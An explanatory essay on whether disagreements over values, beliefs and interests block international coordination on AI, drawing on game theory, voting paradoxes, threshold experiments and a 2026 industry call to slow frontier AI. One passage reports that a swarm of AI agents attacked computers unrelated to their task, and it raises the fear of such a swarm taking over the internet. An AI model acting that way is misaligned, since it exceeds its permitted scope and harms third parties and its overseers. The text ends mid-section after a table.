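# Does human disagreement prevent coordinated governance of AI?

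## Kinds of disagreement and what coordination requires

Coordinated governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means that governments agree on common rules for the technology and keep to them. The usual argument for it is that the risks cross borders. A government can regulate companies on its own soil, but a dangerous system from elsewhere may still reach its citizens, and a country that restrains its own companies may only give a rival the lead. Agreement is hard to reach because governments and the people they answer to differ in what they value, what they believe AI will do, and what they stand to gain from it. The questions are how far those differences prevent joint action, and whether artificial agents, which some people expect to be more consistent and united than humans, would manage any better.

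Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving the strike, are a current case. In October 2026, 163 states backed a United Nations call to negotiate rules for them, according to the Turkish news channel Anews. At a treaty conference in Geneva the next month, more than 95 countries spoke in favor of binding rules, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The conference agreed only to two more years of talks. According to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the treaty has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

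### Values, beliefs and interests

The word "disagreement" covers at least three situations. Suppose two governments, State A and State B, must decide whether to slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. Both expect the same effects from a slowdown, and the costs would fall on them equally. The chance of a catastrophe would fall from 3 percent to 1 percent, and new medicines that AI would have helped to find would arrive ten years late. State A prefers the safer decade, while State B prefers to have the medicines sooner. This is a value disagreement, in which people rank outcomes differently even when they expect the same things to happen. No experiment will end it, because the two governments already agree on every forecast.

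Even with the same values, the two states could disagree about the slowdown. Suppose each would accept it if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 percent and refuse it otherwise, but State A puts the chance at 10 percent and State B puts it at 0.1 percent. This is a belief disagreement, in which people expect different things to happen. Evidence could in principle end it, but evidence about an event that has never happened is hard to get.

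People have a conflict of interest when they gain or lose differently from the same outcome, whether or not they share beliefs and values. Suppose that both governments put the chance at 10 percent, and that both care about their own citizens' safety and income in the same proportions. But the leading AI companies pay their taxes in State A, and State B has no such companies. A slowdown would cost State A a great deal and State B almost nothing, so they disagree about it. One rough test is to imagine the two governments changing countries. If only their interests conflicted, each would adopt the other's argument, whereas a government that objected out of conviction would still object.

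The distinction matters because different kinds of disagreement need different remedies. A payment can make up for State A's lost tax revenue, but persuading a government that doubts the danger is real might take a panel of scientists instead.

Real disputes mix these kinds of disagreement. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible" at present, and its reasons include all of them. Governments differ radically over how important AI will be, and they lack a shared assessment of the risks. Their values are also drifting apart, even between the United States and Europe. As for interests, the United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and has little reason to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification (checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it) if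 that means giving outsiders access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Many developing countries depend on the United States or China for AI, and they put access to it ahead of regulation.

Chatham House lists these barriers without comparing their size. A comparison would be hard because the government that would lose most from a slowdown also has the strongest motive to doubt the danger, so its stated beliefs may really reflect its interests.

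### When agreement is not enough

The two governments might still race even if they shared forecasts and values, were equally rich and advanced, and would both rather hold back together than race each other. In the table below, each state scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with State A's score first.

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
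| **State A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State B holds back, State A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing, since a lone racer takes the whole lead. If State B races, State A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is one point better for State A either way. State B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back than if neither did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Mistrust is therefore not the cause of the problem, because State A would race even if it were certain that State B would hold back. If State B sincerely promised to hold back, State A would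 only learn that it could score 4 by racing.

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into confessing every time (or, in the present example, racing every time). John Nash, after whom game theorists name the stable outcomes of a game, read a draft and was not persuaded by the counterexample. He replied that a long series is a different game from a single round, and that in a series with no fixed end, two players can sustain cooperation if each cooperates until the other defects and never again afterwards. Whether that helps with AI depends on how many rounds there are. States deal with each other year after year, which favours cooperation. But Chatham House describes the prize in the race between the United States and China as an advantage that rivals could not match.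 If the winner did gain such an advantage, the loser might have no later round in which to retaliate.

With more than two parties, the same structure becomes a general collective action problem, in which each party does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Economists study it with the public goods game. Suppose ten states have 10 units each, which they can keep or put into a common pot. The pot is then tripled and shared equally among all ten. Each state ends with 30 units if all contribute and 10 if none do. But each state does better by keeping its units, because it gets back only 3 of the 30 units that its own contribution produces. If it keeps its 10 while the other nine contribute, it ends with 37.

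The holdout in that example is a free rider, but the nine contributors still end up with 27 each, well above where they started. The race between State A and State B is worse for a state that holds back alone, which gets 1, less than the 2 it would get if neither state held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Philip Pettit with drawing attention to such cases. Pettit's main example is disarmament, where a lone holdout can subjugate everyone who has disarmed, so a government has to worry about more than bearing an unfair share of the burden.

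The game would become an assurance game if racing alone were worth less to a state than holding back together, for instance because a lone racer might cause a catastrophe that struck the racer too. Each state would then want to hold back if the other did, and to race if the other raced. The traditional example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Neither hunter has any reason to desert a partner who stays. But staying is the better choice on average only if the chance that the partner stays is above three in four, so a modest doubt is enough to make both hunt hares instead.

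The two games need different remedies. In an assurance game, good verification may be enough, since each side only needs to know that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, that knowledge does not help unless something also changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or the prospect of later retaliation. People dispute which game describes AI better, and a government's answer will depend partly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. A disagreement in belief about that risk can therefore lead two governments to think they are playing different games.

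### Consistency in one agent and in a group

Both states in the race act sensibly by their own standards. A different kind of failure can arise from one person's preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Vienna and Vienna to Rome, and holds a ticket to Vienna. For ten euros each time, a travel agent offers to swap the Vienna ticket for Paris, then Paris for Rome, then Rome for Vienna. The traveller accepts every swap and ends up with the original ticket and thirty euros less, and the agent can begin again. Philosophers call such a person a money pump.

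An internally consistent, or coherent, agent avoids this. Its preferences and actions fit together, and in particular it does not rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. An observer can describe its choices with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. In that description, the agent picks the available outcome with the highest number.

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that circular preferences are irrational only in some cases. A well-known puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn shows why someone might think so. A device passes an electric current through a person's body, and every day for ten years the person may turn it up one notch and collect a thousand dollars. No notch feels any different from the one before, so each step seems reasonable. But at the end the pain is so bad that the person would give back all the money to return to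 the start, which makes their preferences circular. Still, the person ends up somewhere they would pay to leave, so much the same complaint applies as with the traveller.

Consistency also puts no limit on what an agent wants, so two consistent governments can want opposite things. The two governments in the payoff table could be consistent and agree that 3 each is better than 2 each, but still fail to get 3 each because neither can hold the other to a bargain. Consistency within one agent, agreement between agents and the ability to keep a bargain are separate, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

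A group's preferences can also be inconsistent even when each member's preferences are consistent. For example, State C might join States A and B in a vote between a ban on frontier AI development, a licence system, and no rules.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Ban | Licence | No rules |
| State B | Licence | No rules | Ban |
| State C | No rules | Ban | Licence |

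Each of these rankings is reasonable. State C, for instance, might prefer a ban to licences because it fears that licences would go to the companies already ahead, while a ban would at least stop everyone. If the states vote on the options in pairs, the ban beats the licence with the votes of A and C, the licence beats no rules with the votes of A and B, and no rules beats the ban with the votes of B and C. The group's preferences form a circle, as the traveller's did, although no member's do. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. Suppose the winner of the first vote then faces the remaining option. No rules wins if the first vote is between the ban and the licence, but the ban wins if the first vote is between the licence and no rules.

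A better voting system will not remove the problem altogether. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions: it works for any rankings the members may have, always produces a group ranking without circles, ranks one option above another whenever every member does, ranks each pair of options using only the members' rankings of that pair, and gives no single member the power to dictate the result.

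Arrow's result concerns what can happen, and a circle arises only under certain patterns of opinion. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no circle if an odd number of voters all judge the options along one common scale, each liking an option less the further it lies from their favourite. The middle voter's favourite then wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. The natural scale for the three states is strictness, but State C breaks the pattern by ranking the middle option, the licence, last. If State C ranked the licence second, the licence would beat both rivals. Reordering the scale does not help, which Morreau (2014) leaves readers to check in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Each option is some state's last choice, so some state will always rank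 the middle option last. Voters can thus disagree sharply about how strict the rules should be and still reach a stable decision, provided they all judge the options along that scale.

A consensus rule also avoids the circle, but it protects whatever already exists, which for a new technology is usually the absence of rules. Suppose that the three states start with no rules and that all of them must agree to any change. State C blocks the licence, and B and C both block the ban, so there are still no rules. If a ban had been in force first, State A alone could have kept it.

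### Five views of the problem

There are five main views about coordination on AI. The first is that differing beliefs and values are the main obstacle, because governments that cannot agree on how dangerous AI is, or on what a good future would look like, have no common aim. The second is that the main obstacle is conflicting interests, which would lead to a race even among governments that agree about the danger. The third is that governments can coordinate through good rules and bargains without first resolving their disagreements. The fourth is that disagreement is useful, because a variety of judgements protects the world against mistakes that everyone would otherwise make together. The fifth is that artificial agents will be more united than people, and so will succeed at coordination where human governments have failed.

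## The view that differing beliefs and values are the main obstacle

Most governments say they want to coordinate on AI, but they have agreed on very little. Sarosh Nagar and David Eaves call this a paradox in *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (Foreign Policy, 2026). The commitments from the AI summit in India are voluntary, and enforcement of those from the earlier summit in Seoul has been shaky. The usual explanation is that countries have different interests and values. Europe, for instance, is keener than the United States to regulate frontier models. Nagar and Eaves accept that this plays a part, but they think most writers overlook another cause, which is that governments do not agree on what AI is.

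Part of the trouble is that some people use "AI" to mean chatbots such as ChatGPT, some to mean future systems that would exceed human abilities, and others to mean ordinary machine learning, which is software that infers patterns from data. Nagar and Eaves cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare this to having only the word "vehicle" for cars, trucks and every other form of transport. The problem is older than these chatbots. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, described policymakers struggling to define AI in rules for school admissions, home loans and weapons. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine argues that competing beliefs about what AI is determine which systems the law covers.

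Nagar and Eaves give more weight to a second disagreement, about how fast and how far AI will change the world. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a "nontrivial but modest" economic effect, spread over decades and mostly confined to certain office jobs. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to transform nearly every part of society within a very short time. A government that believes Acemoglu can leave AI to its labour ministry, while one that believes Amodei would want a treaty soon. Experts disagree too, so they cannot settle the question for governments. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, opinions differ even within the research and policy communities, and the lack of a unified approach is a major obstacle.

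The second disagreement is harder to get around. Governments could avoid the problem of definition by regulating models according to something measurable, such as the amount of computation used to train them. But they would still have to set a threshold, and that choice would depend on what they expect models above it to do.

Governments that shared the same expectations would not necessarily cooperate. The closest tests of this idea are laboratory games about climate change.

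### Why a known threshold makes people contribute

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) used a game to study whether people can avoid a shared disaster when they do not know how much effort it will take. They did not tell the players that the game was about the climate, and they meant the results to apply to any danger with a threshold, such as the build-up of space debris.

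Four hundred students in Germany played the game in groups of ten. Each player had €1 to buy chips for the group at 10 cents each, and another €10 to buy chips at €1 each. Each also had €20 that they could not spend, so that nobody would end the game in debt. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to every player in the group, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before deciding how much to contribute, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

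An equal share of the 150 chips is 15 each, which costs €6 (ten cheap chips and five expensive ones). If the other nine players contribute their shares, the tenth can save €6 by contributing nothing, but the group then falls short and that player loses €15, plus the 75 cents that the missing chips would have paid back. Even a selfish player should therefore contribute. If nobody else contributes, a selfish player should not, because one player can buy only 20 chips, far short of 150, and a cheap chip costs 10 cents but pays its buyer only 5. This is therefore an assurance game, in which the loss from the disaster deters free riding without anyone having to punish it.

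In another version, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after the players had contributed, with every value from 100 to 200 chips equally likely. Once a group has 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. One percent of €15 is 15 cents, so an expensive chip costs €1 and brings its buyer 20 cents (15 cents from the lower risk and the usual 5 cents). The other nine players also gain 20 cents each, which makes the chip worth €2 to the group. Buying the chip is therefore in the group's interest but not in any player's, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The disaster is just as bad and the average threshold is still 150, but the game has changed because no player's share now decides whether the disaster happens.

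The results were close to what this reasoning predicts. When the players knew that the threshold was 150, eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster. In each of the two that failed, one player had contributed far less than they had pledged. In a third version, the players knew the threshold but not the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded. All ten groups that knew the loss but not the threshold failed, as did ten more that knew neither. Only four of those 20 groups contributed enough to have any chance of success, and the best chance was 20 percent.

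Players who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, an average of 166 chips compared with 152. But their groups contributed only about half as much, 77 chips compared with 151. Of the players who knew the threshold, 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged, while 82 percent of the players who did not know it contributed less than they had pledged.

If governments behave like these players, they would need to know what would trigger an AI catastrophe, but they would not need to agree on exactly how bad it would be.

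Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then worked out how precise that knowledge would have to be. If the threshold lies somewhere within a range of R chips, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R, which is worth 15/R euros to its buyer. A chip costs €1 and returns 5 cents, so it is worth buying only if 15/R is at least 0.95, which holds for ranges of up to about 15.8 chips. They therefore expected groups to succeed with a range of 10 chips and fail with a range of 20, and tested this on 500 students, with ten groups for each range.

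| Threshold | Value of one more expensive chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster for certain | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups with a range of 145 to 155 still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. With a range only ten chips wider, every group failed. (The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they are probably the same sessions and not a second confirmation.)

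### Whether early warnings would help

Knowledge of AI's danger threshold seems far less precise than these groups needed. Climate scientists at least know what to measure. Barrett and Dannenberg cite one estimate that puts the danger point for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. For AI, it is unclear even what to measure. The threshold might be an amount of computation, a level of skill at AI research, or something nobody has thought of. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports an experiment on uncertainty about thresholds. Groups were generally less successful when the threshold was uncertain, and they did worst when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was.

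Some participants in the ITU's discussions called for shared early warning systems, which might narrow the uncertainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested that idea on 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

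Groups that knew the threshold had a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster on average, compared with 42 percent for groups that stayed uncertain. The broad warning did not help (38 percent), but the narrow one raised the chance to 61 percent. The narrow warning clearly increased contributions, though with only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42 to 61 percent could be luck. Even after this warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range rather than the top. They would have been completely safe if each player had contributed $22 instead of $20, but only two of the ten groups contributed that much.

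Uncertainty did less harm here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, where groups facing the widest range of possible thresholds had almost no chance of success. Part of the difference is that the range in this game started at zero, so every dollar added some safety, whereas the first hundred chips in the earlier games added none. But the players were also more generous. Groups that didn't know the threshold contributed 85 percent as much as groups that did, compared with 51 percent in the 2012 experiment. The ten rounds may be one reason, because they let players see whether the others were keeping their word, as governments often can.

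The same three researchers later found that groups can fail even when they know the threshold. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, 750 people played a similar game in groups of five. Every group succeeded when the players knew they needed 100 tokens, half of everything the group owned, but only 64 percent did when they knew they needed 150. Other groups were first told that the threshold was somewhere around 100 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was close to 150. Even when that warning was very precise, only 36 percent reached 150. So if slowing down AI were very expensive, governments might fail to do it even if they agreed on exactly where the danger lay.

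A warning may also come too late. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that people may remain unsure whether superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) is possible, and how dangerous it would be, until relations between states have broken down or someone has built a system that nobody can control.

Not every experiment finds that uncertainty about the threshold does harm. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* found that it had no effect on contributions when the group's total decided the result, but was particularly damaging when the lowest contribution did, since the other players could not make up for it. AI has problems of both sorts. Money for safety research adds up, so one country can make up for another's low spending. But if a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, extra caution by other developers would not prevent it.

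### Shared uncertainty is not disagreement

In most of these games, all the players had the same information about the threshold. They failed to cooperate because uncertainty made free-riding advantageous, not because they disagreed about the danger. The games are good evidence that uncertainty can prevent cooperation, but weaker evidence that disagreement can. They could also support the view that conflicting interests are the real obstacle.

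The payoffs in Barrett and Dannenberg's game give some idea of how much disagreement a group could tolerate. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips, but some of the ten players are convinced there is no threshold. They would contribute nothing, because even a cheap chip costs more than it pays back. If there were two such doubters, the other eight players could still reach 150 by contributing about 19 chips each, at a cost of about €9.75 each, which is less than the €15 they would otherwise lose. With three doubters, the group would miss the threshold, because the remaining seven players can buy only 140 chips between them.

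All doubters in the game are alike, but countries differ in how much they could affect a slowdown. A slowdown would probably fail if the US or Chinese government dismissed the danger, while the government of a country with no frontier AI companies could dismiss it without making much difference.

In *Crossing the Point of No Return*, Fischbacher, Güth and Levati (2011) came closer to real disagreement by giving players different information. The 384 students played in groups of four. Each player had 10 points to keep or contribute and received a number from 3 to 8, and the threshold was the sum of the four numbers. In some groups everyone had the same number and knew it, while in others each player saw only their own. In theory this difference should not matter, because a group reaches the threshold if each player contributes their own number.

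When missing the threshold cost everyone half their earnings, groups with a common number succeeded more often. A fifth of the strategies in those groups followed the number exactly, compared with 7 percent where the numbers were private. Many players with private numbers contributed more than their number when it was low and less when it was high. The researchers had expected this from people who care about equal shares, since a player with an 8 can guess that the others have lower numbers and may feel entitled to contribute less than 8. When missing the threshold cost only 9 percent of earnings, it made no difference whether the numbers were private, and by the end almost every group failed.

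Fischbacher and colleagues compare the common number to a finding from a committee of international experts that all countries accept. But a player who sees only a 3 has no reason to doubt another player's 8, whereas governments can read the same expert report and draw opposite conclusions. A shared report may still be useful. Stangenberg and Xu (2025) found in *You Know, So I Know!* that groups reached an uncertain threshold 12 percentage points more often when players could obtain private information about it. Success rose by another 11 points when players could also see whether their partner had obtained information. So part of the value of information comes from knowing that the other side has it too.

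### When the most optimistic actor decides

Disagreement can do harm more directly when any one actor can go ahead alone. Suppose five AI developers are each deciding whether to release a new kind of system, which is dangerous. All five want only what is best for the world, but each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging the system safe, independently of the others. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one releases the system is about 67 percent. With ten developers, it would be about 89 percent.

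Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If each of N actors independently has a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. None of them has to be selfish or even biased. Their errors can be too pessimistic as often as too optimistic, and the group will still take too many harmful steps because its most optimistic member decides for everyone.

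One of their possible examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an explosion of unprecedented power. He at first vowed to tell no one. After the war began, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

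The figure of 67 percent depends on the five developers making their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same evidence and reasoned the same way, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would be only 20 percent. Real developers read much of the same research, so the true figure would probably fall between the two.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the actors first share their evidence and reasoning, though they expect some disagreement to remain. An actor who still wants to go ahead should then consider why nobody else does. The most likely explanation may be that this actor has made the largest error. Under their "principle of conformity", each actor should become reluctant enough to act alone that the group no longer takes too many harmful steps.

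The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If five governments must all accept a good treaty, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is 67 percent. If each of the 128 parties to the treaty behind the Geneva weapons talks independently had a 1 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance of a veto would be 72 percent. AI has both problems, because a developer can go ahead alone and, under a consensus rule, a single state can block limits on that developer. Honest mistakes would therefore tend to produce too many dangerous systems and too few rules.

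*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the case for conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. In their model, one sufficiently confident person can also ensure that a beneficial step is taken when everyone else is too cautious. Whether people should be free to act alone depends on how many steps are beneficial, how many are harmful, and how much harm the harmful ones do. If a single mistake with AI could be catastrophic, a good record of people acting alone in other fields is not very reassuring.

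### Values that people refuse to trade

Many value disagreements allow a compromise. If one government would accept a ten-year delay to new medicines for the sake of safety and another would accept none, they could settle on five years. Compromise does not work when one side regards the point as non-negotiable. Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for commitments, religious or not, that people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits.

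Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments on such values with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed compromise on the issues in the experiments, and some said that no benefit to their people could ever justify it. This was the position of 46 percent of the settlers on giving up land, 54 percent of the students on both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return, and roughly four in five of the refugees on the right of return.

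Each person then reacted to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99 percent of the West Bank. A second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third added no money but instead had the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return. Ginges and colleagues treated this as a symbolic concession, because Israel would not take in any refugees under the basic deal.

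The money softened opposition among people who had not ruled out compromise, but it made the absolutists, who had ruled it out, angrier and more supportive of violent opposition to the deal. The symbolic concessions instead cut the odds of intense support for violence among the absolutist settlers to about a quarter, and the odds of intense anger among the absolutist students to about half.

The deals were hypothetical, so participants could express outrage without giving anything up. Based on earlier laboratory studies, some researchers had argued that people do give up supposedly sacred values when they are offered enough in return. The participants offered these deals were also not the people who would negotiate a treaty. Atran and Axelrod did interview leaders as well for *Reframing Sacred Values*. They conclude that such values make disputes much harder to resolve, but that presenting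 an issue differently can sometimes help.

A technology can also become a sacred value. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran reports finding the same backfire effect for Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first.

American leadership in AI could be heading the same way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that speakers tied AI to core parts of the national ethos, such as innovation and the defence of democracy, in a way that discouraged criticism. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a policy debate in which people treat holding back regulation as a patriotic duty. If American officials sincerely hold this view, offering them compensation for a slowdown could make them more hostile to it. But companies that want to avoid regulation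 also have a commercial reason to appeal to patriotism. Statements in a hearing don't show whether the speakers would refuse a good offer, but an experiment like the one with the settlers could test that.

Differing values are more likely to block agreement on autonomous weapons. Evidence that a machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do will not persuade someone who believes that a machine must never decide to kill a person. Whether values block foreign inspection of AI companies might depend on why a government objects. A government that fears for its trade secrets might accept a less intrusive inspection, but one that sees any inspection as an insult to its sovereignty might first want a gesture of respect, such as equal inspection of its rival. Most other questions in AI policy are about amounts, such as how long to test a model or how much each party pays for the tests, and people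 can usually compromise on those.

### Agreements between governments that disagree

Governments with different beliefs and values do sign agreements on AI, which is a problem for this view. They have held international summits since the first at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries created a new body at a conference in Shanghai, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*.

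Defenders of the view can reply that governments sign the agreements because they require so little. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) credits each summit with some progress but describes the results so far as limited and non-binding. Two governments with opposite forecasts can both endorse "safe AI" if neither has to act on it. Similarly, when Barrett and Dannenberg's players did not know the threshold, they proposed ambitious targets and then contributed half of what was needed.

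But those players had the same information and the same payoffs, and most of them contributed less than they had pledged because they gained by doing so. Governments would be expected to reach weak agreements if they disagreed about the danger, but also if they agreed about it and each preferred to leave the sacrifice to others. The talks on autonomous weapons are more informative. The 163 states that backed negotiations in October 2026 agreed on a call for rules despite having very different political systems and values.

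Barrett and Dannenberg do not recommend waiting for agreement about the danger either. They expect that science will never locate the climate threshold precisely enough. They advise negotiators to penalize free-riding by other means, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

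## The view that conflicting interests are the main obstacle

A government could be convinced that AI is dangerous and still refuse to slow down, because slowing down alone might only help a rival. If governments reason this way, better science and a shared assessment of the risk would change little. This is hard to test, because parties with opposed interests usually disagree about the danger as well. An exception came in September 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies, who are fierce competitors, all said AI was advancing too fast.

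### Shared alarm without shared restraint

The calls began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

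Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. In July, more than 1,200 people at the leading companies had already asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

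Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but both companies made slowing down conditional on the others. Someone who blames conflicting interests would expect this, because admitting evaluators means giving up some privacy but does not give rivals a lead, as slowing down alone could.

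There are other explanations, though. Rivals that agreed to limit their progress might break competition law, and Amodei says that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. The alarm may also be partly marketing. The Business Times notes that people have sometimes dismissed such warnings that way, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed to sell shares to the public.

Amodei wants China to slow down too, but also to stay behind. His essay proposes a range of possible agreements with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. It also asks the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War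 script* (2026). The two aims are compatible if democracies can slow down safely only while they have a long lead. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

The Chinese government saw the same measures as an attempt to win the race. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan cites, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

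The governments are a less clear example of shared alarm than the companies because they worried about different things. President Trump called the efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Chen Yixin, a Chinese security official, warned about AI in the hands of hostile forces. Each feared the other side's AI, whereas Amodei also fears that people will lose control of AI no matter who builds it.

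### A race between teams that all know the danger

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and all of them know that neglecting safety could cause a disaster.

Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins the race. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works without disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

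"Enmity", which also runs from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and an enmity of 1, and both know these numbers. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, it would score 0.5, and the other team could win by setting its own safety just under 0.2. The other team would do so because it prefers an almost 20 percent chance of success to a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.1 before the other team has no reason to undercut it, so the race ends in disaster 90 percent of the time. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of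 0.2. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than a rival's win, where e is the enmity. But the team also loses d of safety in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ equals 1/n, so the safety level is μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1.

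The table applies these two rules to races in which μ is 1 and all capabilities are equally likely.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capability | Risk of disaster if every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

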